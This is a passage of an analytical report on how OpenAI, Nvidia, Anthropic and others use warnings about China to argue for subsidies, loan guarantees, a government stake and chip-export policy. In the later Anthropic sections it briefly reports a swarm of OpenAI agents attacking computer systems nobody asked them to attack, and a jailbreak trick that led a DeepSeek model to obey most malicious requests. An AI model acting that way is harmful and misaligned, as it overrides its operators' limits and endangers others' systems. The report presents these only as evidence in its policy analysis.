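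The warnings probably did more to support a policy officials already favoured, and to suggest what to buy, than to create the fear of China. That would still be valuable to a contractor, because a budget official who has decided to spend more on AI must choose between computing power, data, drones and research. Wang offered detailed advice on that choice.

### The case for listening to contractors

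The best defence of Wang and Karp is that few other people know enough to give the warning. Scale had worked with both the Army and leading AI laboratories, so Wang could compare military AI with the best commercial work. He told Congress that a trip to China in 2019 had shown him how quickly the country was developing facial recognition and using it for repression. Ignoring everyone with a government contract would exclude many of the people who have seen military AI in use.

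*Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025) takes this view and calls it a "huge mistake" to dismiss such ideas as self-interested hype, because the consequences for the United States could be dire. Responsible Statecraft, which is much more hostile to the industry, accepts that the desires for profit and for keeping America militarily ahead of China are often intertwined. A founder who believes his product will help win a war can pursue both.

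This defence works better for Wang's claims about the Pentagon than for his claims about China's spending. He was well placed to say that the Pentagon wasted most of the data it collected, or that it had started too few new AI projects, but he had no special knowledge of what China spent. For that he relied on a public academic study and a broadcaster's summary of a market forecast, and he drew a more alarming conclusion from each than it supported.

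## OpenAI's requests for public support of data centres, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI was a small laboratory when it asked officials for support in 2017. By March 2025 more than 400 million people were using ChatGPT, and the company and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres with a capacity of ten gigawatts (GW). Few private companies had ever tried to raise so much. Over the next sixteen months OpenAI's executives discussed purchase commitments, tax credits, loan guarantees and finally a government shareholding, either with the US government or in public.

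### The March 2025 submission

The Trump administration had invited proposals for its AI Action Plan, and OpenAI's submission described a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake America by 2030. The table lists OpenAI's main requests and the argument about China, or about foreign competition generally, that it gave for each.

| Request | Argument about China | Public money? |
|---|---|---|
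| Protection from state AI laws for companies that join a voluntary federal programme | State laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so China gains from them | No |
| Easier exports to friendly countries, strict controls on China, coordinated bans on Huawei chips | China will spread its own AI by pressing countries that need its infrastructure funds | No |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use the data anyway, and America will lose the race without it | No |
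| A sovereign wealth fund, government purchase commitments, tax credits and loans for AI infrastructure | Global investment will otherwise flow to projects that the Communist Party backs | Yes |
| A national programme of power lines, fibre and gas pipelines | Delays make American AI less competitive globally | Probably |
| Special zones with quick permits and tax incentives | Global competition justifies a waiver from environmental review | In part |
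| A compact among allies on capital and supply chains | It would compete with China's own infrastructure alliances | Possibly |
| Priority for data centres in orders for turbines and transformers | None specific to this request | No |
| Faster approval and purchase of AI by federal agencies | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration, security services and armed forces | Yes, through contracts |
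| Custom models for national security, and the computing power to run them | Geopolitical competition sets the pace | Yes, through contracts |

OpenAI presented its main financial request as support for "the solutions already proposed by this Administration". The purchase commitments, which the industry calls offtake, would be promises to buy computing power from a data centre before it is built. A developer can show such a promise to a bank as evidence that the project will earn money.

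The argument for this support was weak. OpenAI said, without giving a source, that hundreds of billions of dollars were available to invest in AI infrastructure and would go to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP" if America was slow. But an investor who turns down a data centre in Texas can instead choose one in Norway, or buy government bonds. If so much private money was available, OpenAI also needed to explain why taxpayers should add to it or insure it.

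It explained that data centres take a great deal of capital, "particularly for newcomers" competing with the established cloud companies. That fairly describes OpenAI's position against Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can pay for much of their building out of profits from other businesses. Government credit would have helped OpenAI compete with these American companies at least as directly as it would have helped the United States compete with China.

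OpenAI used its most alarming language about copyright, an issue that involved no government spending. If Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". This is some evidence against the view that the warnings were mainly about money. A court ruling against training on copyrighted works could have damaged OpenAI's whole business, whereas more expensive borrowing would only have slowed its growth.

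### The October 2025 letter on electricity

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI wrote to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, mostly about electricity. The company said that the United States "currently leads the world" in AI but that a shortage of electricity threatened this lead. It called the difference between Chinese and American construction of power plants the "electron gap" and proposed a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year.

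OpenAI's target for new power capacity each year is about twice what the United States added in 2024 and less than a quarter of what China added, so meeting it would narrow the gap in annual construction but leave it large. The target is also ten times Stargate's entire planned capacity. Most of the new power would have gone to other users, so the target is hard to dismiss as a favour to one company.

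In the letter, OpenAI asked for public money for American manufacturers through grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans and loan guarantees, especially where China was distorting the market in materials such as copper, electrical steel and rare earths. It also asked for federal loans and grants to speed up transmission lines, and for a strategic reserve of raw materials like the one the government keeps for petroleum. It proposed a "Classified Stargate", a set of secure data centres for defence and intelligence agencies that private investors would help finance.

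Of OpenAI's requests, the one most directly tied to its own finances was for a wider tax credit. The Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which Congress created in 2022, goes to companies that build chip factories in the United States. OpenAI asked the White House to work with Congress to extend it to chipmakers' suppliers, electrical equipment, AI servers and AI data centres.

The electron gap justifies some of these requests better than others. OpenAI said that data-centre builders often waited more than two years for critical equipment, so a credit for transformer factories might relieve a real shortage of power. A credit for data centres would increase demand for power without, on its own, adding to the supply. OpenAI defended the wider credit differently, saying it would make investment cheaper and speed up construction.

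The letter also made an economic case for the subsidies that did not depend on China. It cited OpenAI's internal forecast that the first $1 trillion spent on AI infrastructure could add more than 5 per cent to economic growth over three years, and it promised work for electricians, mechanics and other tradespeople.

### How the tax credit would work

A tax deduction reduces a company's taxable income, while a tax credit reduces the tax itself. At the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, a $100 deduction saves a profitable company $21, and a $100 credit saves it $100.

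Congress raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 per cent of the qualifying investment in July 2025. If a company spent $10 billion on a data centre and all of it qualified, the credit would be worth $3.5 billion. Ignoring smaller effects on its other taxes, the company would in effect pay $6.5 billion. Investors who want a return of 10 per cent a year would then need $650 million of annual profit from the site instead of $1 billion. Some projects that looked unprofitable would become worth building, which is what OpenAI meant when it wrote that the credit would "lower the effective cost of capital".

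A company can claim this tax credit as a cash payment even if it is losing money and has no tax bill to reduce. Many other credits are of little immediate use to such a company. However, the payment goes to whoever owns the qualifying property, and OpenAI works with partners such as Oracle on its sites. Where a partner owns the building or the servers, OpenAI would gain only if the partner passed on some of the saving through lower charges.

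If the entire $500 billion for Stargate qualified at 35 per cent, the credit would be worth $175 billion. The real figure would be lower, because some spending would fall outside any definition Congress adopted and some sites might be finished too early to qualify. Even half that amount would be a very large subsidy. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft could claim the same percentage on their own data centres, so the credit would help OpenAI catch up with richer American companies less than a loan guarantee would.

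### The "backstop" dispute

The first request to become public was for a loan guarantee. On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in a Wall Street Journal interview that the government could help to finance AI infrastructure. According to Common Dreams' *Warning Against Taxpayer Bailout for Big Tech, Critics Fume*, she said a federal guarantee could "drop the cost of the financing" and increase the amount OpenAI could borrow. In her most controversial remark, reported by The Edge Singapore, she suggested that the government "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen".

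A backstop is a promise to cover losses if the borrower cannot. Friar retracted her suggestion of one the same day, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point", as Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reported. She said instead that American strength in technology depended on industrial capacity, with business and government each "playing their part". *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) presents the two statements together. Her later statement is so general that almost any industrial policy would fit it.

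Sam Altman was more definite the next day. "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters," he wrote in a post that Tom's Hardware quotes, adding that governments should not pick winners or losers. He made an exception for chip factories. OpenAI had discussed federal loan guarantees for them, Truthout reported, and he presented these as something the government itself wanted.

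David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, had already replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that America had at least five major developers of frontier models and that if one failed, others would take its place. On 7 November unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

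SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025) and reports in other outlets described the request in the October letter that same day. Ten days before OpenAI said it wanted no guarantees for its data centres, it had asked for a different kind of public money that would help pay for them.

Altman's denial was consistent with the October letter, which asked for loan guarantees only for manufacturers and electricity projects. It was less consistent with the March submission, in which OpenAI supported "government offtake and guarantees" for AI infrastructure, along with tax credits, loans and other forms of "credit enhancement", a financial term for anything that makes a lender more confident of repayment. The "guarantees" may have been guarantees of demand, since OpenAI said they would assure markets that there would be buyers. Credit enhancement is closer to what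 Friar described. OpenAI may have changed its mind between March and November, or Altman may have distinguished between help for the whole industry and help for OpenAI alone.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, didn't accept the denials. She wrote to Sacks and Kratsios on 18 November and compared the industry with earlier borrowers who took on debt, made risky bets and then demanded a rescue (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI*, 2025). In January she wrote to Altman about the gap between OpenAI's spending commitments and its revenue. She said OpenAI "appears to be privatizing profits" while looking for ways to leave the public with the cost of failure (Senator Warren's office, *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests*, 2026). As evidence of a deliberate strategy,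 she relied mostly on the requests themselves.

### What a loan guarantee is worth

Friar was right that a government guarantee lowers borrowing costs. Lenders charge risky borrowers more to make up for the loans that go bad, and a guarantee removes that risk for the lender.

Suppose a bank can earn 4 per cent on a safe one-year loan. An AI company wants to borrow, and the bank estimates a 5 per cent chance that it will default, in which case the bank would expect to recover 40 per cent of the debt. On average, the bank gets back 97 cents of every dollar owed. To average $104 for each $100 it lends, it must ask for $104 ÷ 0.97, or about $107.20, which is an interest rate of 7.2 per cent. If the government guarantees the whole debt, the bank can charge 4 per cent.

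In a downturn the chance of default might rise to 20 per cent. The bank would then expect to receive 88 cents for each dollar owed and would have to charge about 18.2 per cent interest. The table gives the results for a loan of $10 billion. All the rates are invented for illustration.

| | Ordinary year | Downturn |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default | 5% | 20% |
| Interest rate without a guarantee | 7.2% | 18.2% |
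| Interest rate with a guarantee | 4% | 4% |
| Interest saved in the year | $0.32 billion | $1.42 billion |
| Government's average loss | $0.31 billion | $1.25 billion |

In an ordinary year the company saves about $320 million in interest, and the government most likely pays nothing. But in the one case in twenty where the company defaults, the government must pay more than $6 billion. Averaged over all cases, the government loses about $310 million, nearly as much as the company saves. The guarantee has moved the risk from the bank to the taxpayer. A government can charge the borrower a fee to cover its expected loss, which would remove much of the subsidy if officials judged the risk correctly.

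The downturn column understates the difference. Few banks would lend to a company that needed to pay 18 per cent, because a borrower that desperate is likely to be in worse trouble than it admits, so without the guarantee there might be no loan at all. The government would also be paying out when its tax revenue was falling and other companies wanted help.

### The proposal for a 5 per cent stake

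In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper proposing a "Public Wealth Fund" of donated shares, which seemed to be the opposite of asking for public support. Altman had first suggested a government shareholding to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to a CNBC report cited by Tom's Hardware. A person familiar with the talks told Semafor that Altman had in mind something between the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, and the Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

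In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half of the large AI companies' shares through a one-time tax. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told Sanders he also wanted the public to own part of these companies but could not support 50 per cent. According to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), President Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called a possible partnership with the public "a beautiful thing".

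On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 per cent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. The stake would go into a fund, to which other American developers would contribute similar shares. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) names Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants but says that none had commented publicly. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, said that Anthropic was "sitting it out".

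OpenAI would donate the shares, so the government would pay nothing and OpenAI's existing owners would bear the cost. If the company issued new shares to the fund, every existing owner's percentage stake would shrink by a twentieth, and that of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI would fall from 26 to 24.7 per cent. By contrast, the government gave up $8.9 billion for about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, partly by converting grants it had promised the company into shares.

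The proposal also reversed one from March 2025, when OpenAI supported a sovereign wealth fund through which the government would invest in AI infrastructure. In the 2026 version, AI companies would contribute shares to the fund. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $125 per American, and a 5 per cent return would pay each person roughly $6 a year.

### Why critics see a hidden guarantee

A government that owns part of a company has a reason to keep it from failing. Lenders may therefore charge the company less interest, even if the government has promised them nothing. An opinion article from Blaze Media (2026) predicted that Americans would end up supporting another "too big to fail" technology bubble while hoping to get rich from it. On this view, OpenAI would give the government shares and get in return the backstop that the White House had refused it in November.

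Shareholders have no legal duty to repay a company's creditors, and they are the last to recover anything if the company fails. A government that had been given its shares could let them become worthless without losing any money it had spent on them. The shares would act as a hidden guarantee only if lenders expected politicians to rescue OpenAI anyway, perhaps because millions of voters had been told that they owned part of it.

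This would be an expensive guarantee. Suppose that OpenAI and its partners borrowed $400 billion, roughly the investment that the company planned in October 2025 to make over three years, and that the government's presence cut the interest rate by one percentage point. They would save $4 billion a year and need more than ten years to recover the $42.6 billion. A larger rate cut or a rescue in a crisis would shorten that time.

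A government stake may offer OpenAI more important benefits than cheaper borrowing. It can bring in customers. After the government bought a stake in Intel, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, telephoned technology leaders and asked them to consider Intel when they needed chips, according to a speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points to a regulatory conflict of interest, since a government with a stake would profit from models whose release it might need to limit. The White House had recently asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Altman had raised the idea of a stake more than a year earlier, so that dispute can't be its origin, but it may have made the idea more attractive.

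The threat of a larger transfer may have done so too. Sanders's bill would take OpenAI shares worth $426 billion at the March valuation, ten times what the company was offering. Alex Karp of Palantir thought neither proposal would last and predicted full nationalisation.

OpenAI's stated reason for the proposal is that the public should share in the gains from AI. Altman told officials that a financial interest in the company was the best way to do this, according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times. That argument does not involve China, so the proposal is poor evidence that OpenAI uses warnings about China to get money, even if the critics are right about the guarantee.

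The last firm news of the proposal dates from July 2026, when Axios' source called the talks "very preliminary" and neither the White House nor OpenAI had confirmed the terms. A stake of this size would probably need an act of Congress, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Nobody had decided who would run the fund or whether its shares would carry voting rights.

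### Public money beside private money

OpenAI has received very little public money by the standards of its industry. In March 2026 it completed a funding round of $122 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That is about 600 times the $200 million ceiling of its agreement with the Pentagon. The US government's purchase of Intel shares was equal to about 7 per cent of the round.

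The sums OpenAI sought were much larger. A tax credit on all of Stargate could have been worth $175 billion, more than the $122 billion funding round, though it would have come over several years and partly to other companies. The request was worth making even if it was unlikely to succeed, because a company can reasonably value a one-in-a-hundred chance of $175 billion at $1.75 billion, and a letter to the White House costs very little.

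It seems more likely that OpenAI wanted almost any favourable policy, including subsidies, than that public money was its main motive. It announced the $500 billion plan nine months before it asked for the tax credit, and by October it expected to secure the whole commitment ahead of schedule without the credit. In March it also used the China argument to support requests about copyright and state laws, which may have mattered more to it.

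However, OpenAI's private funding was less secure than it appeared from the headline figures. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026) reported that Nvidia's talks about investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI broke down in January 2026. Nvidia put $30 billion into the March round instead. Amazon promised $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depended on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone. The speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations said that OpenAI had raised only about a third of the $122 billion and that Altman was "in financial trouble".

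If that is even partly true, comparing totals leaves out much of the value of government support. In a good year OpenAI can raise more from investors in one round than it could hope to get from the federal government, but those investors may disappear in a bad year, and a guarantee could then decide whether the company survives. A company with huge fixed commitments might therefore want government backing even if it never expected to use the money.

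Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, argues that OpenAI's situation has no parallel with that of the banks, since failure is normal in Silicon Valley. Governments rescue banks largely because one collapse can bring down others. But a government may also rescue a company that it considers essential to national power. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, compares OpenAI with a commercial champion that Britain propped up with subsidies because its collapse would have weakened the empire.

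A warning about China can lower OpenAI's borrowing costs even if Washington grants none of its requests. The more firmly officials believe that America needs OpenAI to stay ahead of China, the more reason lenders have to expect a government rescue, and the less interest they will charge. Sacks's answer in November 2025 weakened that expectation, because a country with five frontier developers could lose one and still compete.

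## Nvidia and Anthropic: the same rival, opposite policies on chips

Some of the loudest warnings about China concern whether American companies may sell advanced AI chips there, a decision that would cost taxpayers almost nothing. Nvidia says America risks losing the race if these sales are blocked, while Anthropic says it risks losing if they are allowed. Neither company is mainly asking for a subsidy, but each would benefit from the policy it recommends.

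### What Huang said about the race

Within about a week in autumn 2025, Jensen Huang said that America was well ahead, then that China was going to win, and hours later that China was "nanoseconds behind". The first two claims can both be true, since a country can lead today and lose later, but the first and third are harder to reconcile. In the last statement, Huang added that it was "vital that America wins by racing ahead and winning developers worldwide", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says China is Going to Win AI Race*.

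Accounts of Jensen Huang's Financial Times interview differ on why he expected China to win. Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks* mentions cheaper energy and looser regulation, while *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) lists Western cynicism and export restrictions. *Will China win the AI race?*, by the London academics Starrs and Slabaugh (2025), adds China's research talent and the risk that the American ban on chip sales would spur Beijing to catch up. Of these reasons, only the ones about exports concern what Nvidia may sell. Regulation and expensive electricity hurt the company indirectly, by slowing its customers.

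Huang's estimate of China changed a great deal in those few days, but he still advised letting American companies build and sell as widely as possible.

### The case for selling

According to Reuters' *China Will Win AI Race Says Jensen Huang* (2025), Huang argues that barring Nvidia from China will keep the country's huge population of AI developers from using American technology, and that America will eventually lose its lead as a result.

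The argument depends on software as much as on chips. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through a software platform called CUDA, and a team that has written its code for CUDA must rewrite and retest much of it to use Huawei's chips. Few Chinese companies have much reason to do this while they can buy from Nvidia, but a US export ban would leave them no choice. On this view, a ban would give Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, a protected home market. Its Chinese customers' engineers would find and fix the faults in its software, their orders would pay for its next chip, and in time Huawei could offer its chips and software to the rest of the world.

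Huang's side also sees China's dependence on American chips as a source of leverage, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls. But dependence gives Washington leverage only if it is prepared to stop the sales one day, and Nvidia objects whenever it tries. Beijing would also have to accept being dependent, and Rhodium Group describes it as trying to do without American chips to build up its own industry. If Beijing will support Huawei whatever Washington does, the sales add to China's computing power and give Washington little lasting influence.

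Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded in January 2026 that spreading American technology abroad may make sense for telecoms equipment, but that AI is far more powerful and has much larger consequences, according to Analytics India Magazine.

People who don't sell chips have made arguments similar to Huang's. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) warned that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers short of computing power were learning to use it more efficiently. It added that overly broad controls could cost American companies sales while doing little for American leadership. Nvidia's revenue may explain why Huang makes this argument so often, but it can't be the only reason people believe it.

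### What Washington has allowed

American policy on these sales has changed direction several times, and since 2025 the government has demanded a share of the proceeds.

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration bans sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia designs a reduced version, the H800, for Chinese customers. |
| October 2023 | The administration bans the H800 too. Nvidia offers the H20, which is less efficient for training models and better suited to running them. |
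| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, which halts sales. Nvidia takes a charge of $4.5 billion. |
| August 2025 | The administration agrees to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. |
| December 2025 | President Trump says that Nvidia may sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers if the government gets 25 per cent. |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department changes its licensing rules to open the way for the H200 and a comparable AMD chip. |
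| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts the renting of American computing power in overseas data centres to Chinese AI developers. |

Because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government takes its 25 per cent as a tariff when the chips, made in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China. If Nvidia supplied the entire $50 billion Chinese market that Huang has described, Washington would collect $12.5 billion a year. Nvidia is offering to pay the government here, whereas critics say companies invoke China to get government money. A different problem is that officials who must judge whether a sale endangers national security now also have a financial reason to approve it.

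Permission to sell hasn't given Nvidia dependable revenue. In January 2026 Chinese authorities reportedly cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s. Yet Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China when it forecast $130 billion in sales for the final quarter of its fiscal year, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

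China also matters less to Nvidia than it did when Huang said that China would win. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103 per cent in a year. A $50 billion Chinese market would have equalled about 22 per cent of Nvidia's annual sales at the rate of late 2025, but only about 11 per cent a year later. That is still a large sum, and in the longer term Nvidia also worries that Huawei could grow strong in China and then compete with it everywhere else.

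Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after revelations of extramarital affairs, one of them with a suspected Chinese spy. The woman was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Elon Musk and David Sacks have cast doubt on the spying allegation. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the office in charge of export controls. If those reports are true, they are better evidence of Nvidia's influence in Washington than anything Huang said about the race. The department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies later that month.

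The scandal strengthened the opponents of chip sales in both parties. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus on limiting exports. Scissors and Wong (2026), of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, wrote in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". But neither the scandal nor the reaction to it shows whether selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on America. Huang had long argued publicly that it would, and Nvidia's interest in selling chips is enough to explain why.

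### Amodei's essay on DeepSeek

Amodei published his best-known case for export controls, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1 and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent. In it, he called many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership "greatly overstated". A company that relied on alarm might instead have presented R1 as proof that China was about to take over.

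Amodei argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what people should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of about four each year. He also put V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, behind the best American models by a factor of two. A Chinese model that cost an eighth as much as American models developed a year earlier would therefore have been on trend. DeepSeek said that V3 had cost about $6 million to train. Eight times that is $48 million, which is consistent with the "few $10M's" that Amodei said Anthropic had spent on a comparable model.

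He then argued that the controls mattered more than ever. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to make. If China could get that many, both countries would have such systems, and China might then put more of its talent and capital into military uses and take a commanding lead. If it couldn't, only America and its allies would have them, at least for a time. He did not think smuggling could fill the gap, because a hundred billion dollars of trade is much harder to hide than a billion. He wanted Washington to ban exports of the H20 to China.

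In the essay, Amodei took DeepSeek's success as a sign that China was a serious competitor and that controls should be tighter, and its mixed collection of chips as a sign that the existing controls were working. It is hard to say what a Chinese company could have achieved that would have counted against the controls. Huang's case has the same weakness, because he can treat Chinese purchases as proof of dependence and Huawei's growth as proof that bans backfire.

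Washington did restrict the H20 three months later, but it reversed that decision within another four months. Anthropic's advice may have had some influence on the restriction, but if so, Nvidia's advice soon had more influence.

### From the March 2025 submission to the 2026 essays

In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House six recommendations for the government's AI Action Plan. The main ones were stronger security around AI models, tighter limits on chip exports and much more energy infrastructure, as Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported. Anthropic also wanted federal agencies to adopt AI faster, which could bring it contracts. This was the closest Anthropic came to asking for public money in the submission, and it was much more modest than OpenAI's requests that month.

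When the Trump administration moved to allow H200 sales to China, Amodei called the idea "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). In an essay the same month, he wrote that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips and that there was no reason to give its AI industry "a giant boost" in the years that would matter most (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

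Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible worlds. In one, Washington has stopped chip smuggling, closed off overseas data centres and prevented Chinese companies from copying American models, and America leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it has done none of this, and Chinese models are a few months behind, cheap and used all over the world. Anthropic asks for export enforcement, legal action against copying and government help in promoting American AI abroad. Anthropic would not receive the public money spent on larger enforcement budgets.

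By then Anthropic was describing China in more worrying terms. In January 2025 Amodei had played down DeepSeek. The May 2026 paper said that Chinese companies were "not far behind" on model quality. In July Anthropic was saying that they were rapidly closing the gap by copying, according to Seth (2026), *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, in the South China Morning Post. Its view of smuggling had changed too. The paper called Chinese evasion of the controls "an open secret" and cited a criminal case over $2.5 billion of servers. Anthropic kept asking for tighter chip controls throughout. Like Huang, it changed its estimate of China more readily than its advice, although the change took sixteen months and Anthropic had new evidence to cite.

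### Why Anthropic says a lead allows caution

Anthropic's argument for chip controls rests partly on its fear that the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI for repression and war. It gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic wrote that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

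The other part of the argument is about safety. If two countries are level, a company that stops to test its model may fall behind, and a government may fear that a safety law would have the same effect. A lead gives them time to take these precautions. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead and wants five months to investigate a dangerous fault. That would reduce its lead to one month, which few executives or presidents would accept. With a lead of eighteen months, the same delay would leave thirteen. The lead might shrink by less than the full five months, because Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to learn from during the delay.

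Anthropic has some evidence that the Chinese companies would be less careful if they were ahead. The May paper said that only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by the previous year. It also cited tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

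The link between controls and caution became much more important to Anthropic in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies first let outside evaluators work alongside their staff, that companies in democracies then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments finally try to reach an agreement with China. In the same essay, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China".

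In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law setting speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. He still opposed a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wanted America to negotiate with China while "holding the line on export controls". As Rhodium Group explains, anyone who thinks that AI is dangerous enough to need a speed limit at home, and that China must not win, has to slow China down as well.

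A lead over China allows American companies to be cautious but doesn't ensure that they will be. Alexandr Wang says Chinese models were more than a year behind in 2023, which is about the lead Anthropic now hopes for. American companies raced one another then instead of using the lead to slow down. Amodei thinks a pause would have been useless at that point, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. Still, an American company with no close Chinese rival would have American ones, which is why his plan also calls for an agreement among companies in democratic countries. He admits that some forms of it would be legally difficult without government support.

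Others who share his fears doubt that 12 to 24 months would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead is nowhere near that long, so he would pause now and try very hard to reach a deal with Beijing. If he is right, export controls could improve America's bargaining position, but the country would still need a deal.

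### What Anthropic gains

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, some of which give away models that do much of what Claude does. Export controls that leave those developers short of chips make them weaker competitors. The controls may also help Anthropic get more chips. It uses processors designed by Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's, and all of them are made with the same limited supply of factory capacity and memory, so blocking chip sales to China may free capacity for chips that Anthropic can use. Since Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, it has little Chinese revenue to lose if Beijing retaliates.

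Anthropic does not always separate its own interest from the country's. Tarun Chhabra, speaking for the company, told the Senate in December 2025 that each part of the competition with China was critical to ensuring that American developers of frontier models, which include Anthropic, "remain dominant".

Anthropic might profit from a slowdown too. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for one when his company was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei had written that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage". A slowdown would preserve Anthropic's lead if it limited how fast every company may improve its models, but a ceiling on how capable models may be would let rivals catch up.

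### What Anthropic gave up

Several of Anthropic's decisions are harder to explain by profit. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, even those operating outside China, and it says the ban cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. It was then making about $5 billion a year in sales, so this was a real sacrifice if the figure is right. But the ban also helped Anthropic commercially, by removing customers who might have used Claude to train competing models and by making its warnings about China look more sincere in Washington.

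Amodei took a different risk when he attacked the H200 sales and compared Nvidia to an arms dealer. Nvidia had agreed only two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic needed its chips. A chief executive who thought only of the next few quarters probably would not have taken that risk.

Anthropic also put government money at risk. In a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, it refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. If the company were warning about China mainly to win contracts, it would be odd for it to lose them over such a principle.

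Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Anthropic had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Six weeks is a long time in a market where rivals release models every few months, but the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of its belief in the law he was proposing. He was certainly trying to impress legislators, though he could have done so with a smaller sacrifice. A company that expected China to catch up within weeks would also have been unlikely to wait. The delay fits Anthropic's published estimate that America is at least several months ahead.

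### Critics in America and China

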